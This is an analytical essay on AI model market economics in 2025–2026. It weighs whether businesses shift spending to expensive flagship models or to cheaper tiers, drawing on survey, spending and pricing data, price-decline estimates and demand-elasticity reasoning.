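In 2025, buyers seemed to choose the better model. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. In the previous year, 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and only 11 percent had changed provider. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 percent of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude Sonnet 4, while the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83 to 16 percent. Menlo concluded that rather than save money by staying on older models,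 customers "just move en masse to the best performing one".

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. A bigger weakness is that Sonnet 4 cost the same as Sonnet 3.5, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic also sold a stronger model, Opus 4, at five times that price. The move to Sonnet 4 showed that customers would accept a better model at the same price, but not that they would pay more for one.

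Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 at double the price of its previous top model. Hammond (2026), in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, used data from the payments company Ramp to report that Fable's share of companies' spending on Anthropic had levelled off at about 11 percent after two months. Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main reasons were Fable's price and the ability of older models to do most business work.

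Some of the weakness had other causes. Anthropic had to suspend Fable three days after its release because of an American export-control order, and restored access only on July 1. Government rules on data retention also put some customers off.

The cheaper tools in the headline were mostly not small models. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable made up 6 percent of the tokens that companies bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the dollars they spent. Companies therefore paid about half as much per token, on average, for Anthropic's other models as for Fable. Haiku 4.5's list price was only a tenth of Fable's, so most of the other spending probably went to models larger than Haiku. By late August, companies were spending more on Anthropic's Opus 5, released in late July, than on Fable.

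The developer Drew Breunig described the same change from inside a software team, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August. Before Fable, Breunig saw little point in improving the software around a model or how a team feeds it information, because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less and hide most of the problems. Fable was excellent but expensive, and Opus was good enough for most code. "So we started to think about what work went where," Breunig wrote.

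Menlo's finding therefore holds only partly. Customers still switch quickly to a new model at a price they are used to, as they did with Opus 5, but in 2026 they did not switch to the best model when it cost more.

### Tokens and dollars give different answers

A company that sends 98 percent of its tokens to GPT-6 Luna and 2 percent to GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs eighty times as much per token, spends 62 percent of its money on Astra. Whether it appears to prefer the cheaper model therefore depends on whether we count tokens or dollars.

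Real data has the same split. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers traffic through a service that lets developers call models from many companies. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates the whole business market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, track American companies that pay through Ramp.

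| Source | Cheaper models counted | Share of usage | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | open-weight | 29% | under 4% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | open-weight | 19% | 4% |
| Ramp, September (usage) and October (spending) 2026 | all but Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra | 55% | 30.5% |

Each source has a bias. Vercel's customers build websites and apps, and Vercel values all usage at list price, ignoring discounts. Menlo has also invested in the reseller OpenRouter. Ramp's token figures come from a sample that over-represents technology companies, which Ramp thinks makes Fable look more popular than it is.

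None of the rows measures the lower tier alone. Open-weight models include Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Ramp's cheaper group includes mid-sized models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra. Ramp credited those two with much of the growth in usage in late summer, after some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Many buyers who gave up the flagship evidently moved down one tier rather than to the cheapest models.

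Developers who use OpenRouter choose even cheaper models. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that in one week of August 2026, six models accounted for 80 percent of the volume among its most-used models. They cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5, and scored about 77 percent as high. But OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same work. People who use a reseller to compare hundreds of models are also likely to care more than most about price. YipitData, a market data company, found that large companies buying models through cloud providers did the opposite, moving more of their tokens to high-end models during 2026.

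The type of work explains some of this disagreement. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that programmers on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud used models close to the best available, while people doing translation and role-play mostly used much weaker ones. In June 2026, Anthropic received at least 72 percent of Vercel's spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes are expensive.

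In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that small open-weight models, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, were losing share, while those with 15 to 70 billion were gaining. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, questions what that decline means, since developers design small models to run efficiently. A model running on someone's laptop or phone sends nothing through OpenRouter, so its traffic doesn't measure local use.

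Companies also seem to buy more expensive models as they gain experience. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, grouped companies by how long they had been spending on AI. Models that cost more than $15 per million output tokens accounted for 25 percent of spending after a company's first month and 64 percent by its twenty-first. This is evidence against the idea that companies start with the flagship and learn to economize. But companies that have bought AI for 21 months are early adopters and probably employ many programmers, so the rise may partly reflect which companies started early.

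### What Airbnb and DoorDash run

Spending data can entirely miss the use of a cheap model. An investigation published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that companies chose the models for their low cost, near-flagship performance and the freedom to customize them.

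IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers, so this use doesn't appear in any developer's revenue.

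The committees wanted to warn about a security risk, which gave them a reason to stress how far the models had spread. Their examples are a few large technology companies with engineers who can run their own models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. That suggests some companies will keep a cheap model after a better one comes along, because replacing it costs more than the tokens.

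Airbnb's summaries show why a company would want such a model. Suppose each one requires reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200. At November 2026 prices, 250,000 summaries a day would cost $75 a day with GPT-6 Luna, or about $27,000 a year, and $6,000 a day with GPT-6.2 Astra, or about $2.2 million a year. A company might well pay $27,000 a year to have every support call summarized, but few would pay $2.2 million.

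### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also found that the cost of running the newest flagship models on the same kinds of test was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer.

OpenAI reported a steeper, 17-fold fall in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Luna, after its price cut, matched the flagships of a year earlier at about 6 cents on the dollar. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship weeks earlier, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Sol's list price was 20 percent of Astra's, so the rest of the saving came from using fewer tokens or cheaper ones, such as cached input.

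If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, an eightyfold price gap will close in about 20 months, and what Astra can do at $8 and $40 in late 2026 would be available at Luna's price in the summer of 2028. At fivefold a year, it would take until the summer of 2029. These projections depend on benchmarks, and developers can tune new models to well-known tests, so the cost of real work may fall more slowly.

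### Will the better model become cheap enough?

Falling prices could make the small tier unnecessary, because the dollar savings from using it shrink even if the price ratio between tiers stays the same. For the million support messages in the earlier example, a lower-tier model saves $4,345 compared with a flagship. If both prices fell 13-fold each year, the saving would be $334 after one year and $26 after two. A company might then use the flagship for everything to avoid having to choose between models.

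The cost of fixing mistakes strengthens this argument, because wages don't fall with token prices. For the earlier pair of models, where the small one succeeded 80 percent of the time and the large one 95 percent, the large one was the better buy if a mistake cost more than $5.27 to fix. If both prices fell 13-fold, that threshold would drop to 41 cents. A second 13-fold fall would bring it to 3 cents, about what an average American worker earns in three seconds.

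The calculation assumes that the small model's success rate stays at 80 percent, but small models improve too and can catch up on a fixed task. If the small model reached 94 percent while the large one stayed at 95, the threshold after one year of falling prices would be $6.08, higher than before. The small tier remains worthwhile on tasks where its success rate catches up faster than the price gap shrinks. The gap may not shrink, since Anthropic's most expensive model cost five times as much as its cheapest in November 2025 and eighty times as much a year later.

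### Or do cheap models create their own work?

The opposite view is that prices fall through the small tier. A provider first reaches a new level of ability with an expensive model, then trains a cheaper one to match it, and each price cut makes more work worth paying for. Providers would keep selling small models because they would always be the cheapest way to do what last year's flagship did.

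Customer support teams may be choosing the cheaper tier. Kharazian found that their share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October, a period that included OpenAI's 80 percent price cut for Luna. Kharazian thinks chatbots are a possible cause, and that cheaper, faster models suit them. But Ramp had only just begun to publish spending by department, and it didn't report which models the support teams bought.

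Whether a price cut creates enough new work to keep spending up depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is e and the price falls by a factor of f,

spending after ÷ spending before = fᵉ⁻¹

With a 13-fold fall in price, spending falls by 40 percent if the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, rises by 29 percent if it is 1.1, and more than triples if it is 1.5.

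Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand just above 1, and concluded that lower prices are unlikely to expand the whole market much in the short run. They compared daily prices for the same model at different hosting companies, so some of the response comes from customers who switch hosts without using more tokens. The estimate is a poor guide to the long run, though, because companies need more than a day after a price cut to build something like a new support system.

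Cheap models can also matter without selling much. Kharazian puts open-weight models at about 1 percent of business spending on AI, not counting models that companies run themselves. Kharazian argues that their larger effect is to limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, much as a budget airline holds down fares on routes where most people fly with other airlines.

### What evidence would settle it

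The most useful evidence would be each tier's share of spending and tokens at the same companies over several years. If better models are making small ones unnecessary, companies should move existing jobs to more expensive tiers as prices fall, and the cheapest tier's share of both tokens and spending should shrink. If small models keep creating new uses, existing jobs should stay on the cheapest tier and companies should add new kinds of jobs there.

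Spending alone could be misleading. When Anthropic cut Haiku's price by 90 percent, customers had to use ten times as many tokens to spend the same amount, so Haiku could lose share of spending even if its use grew fivefold. The definition of a tier also has to stay fixed. Kharazian counted Sol among the top models in November, but GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million output tokens, would no longer qualify under the $15 limit Kharazian used in December. A price cut could then look like a move to cheaper models even if every customer kept using the same model.

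The evidence covers months rather than years, and it is mixed. Experienced companies are spending a rising share of their budgets on expensive models, which suggests that buyers spend their savings on quality. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries, however, are the kind of work that only a cheap model makes affordable. Google already sells no current model at Haiku's price. If Anthropic or OpenAI also raised the price of its cheapest model with each generation, that would be an early sign that the low end of the market is not worth serving.
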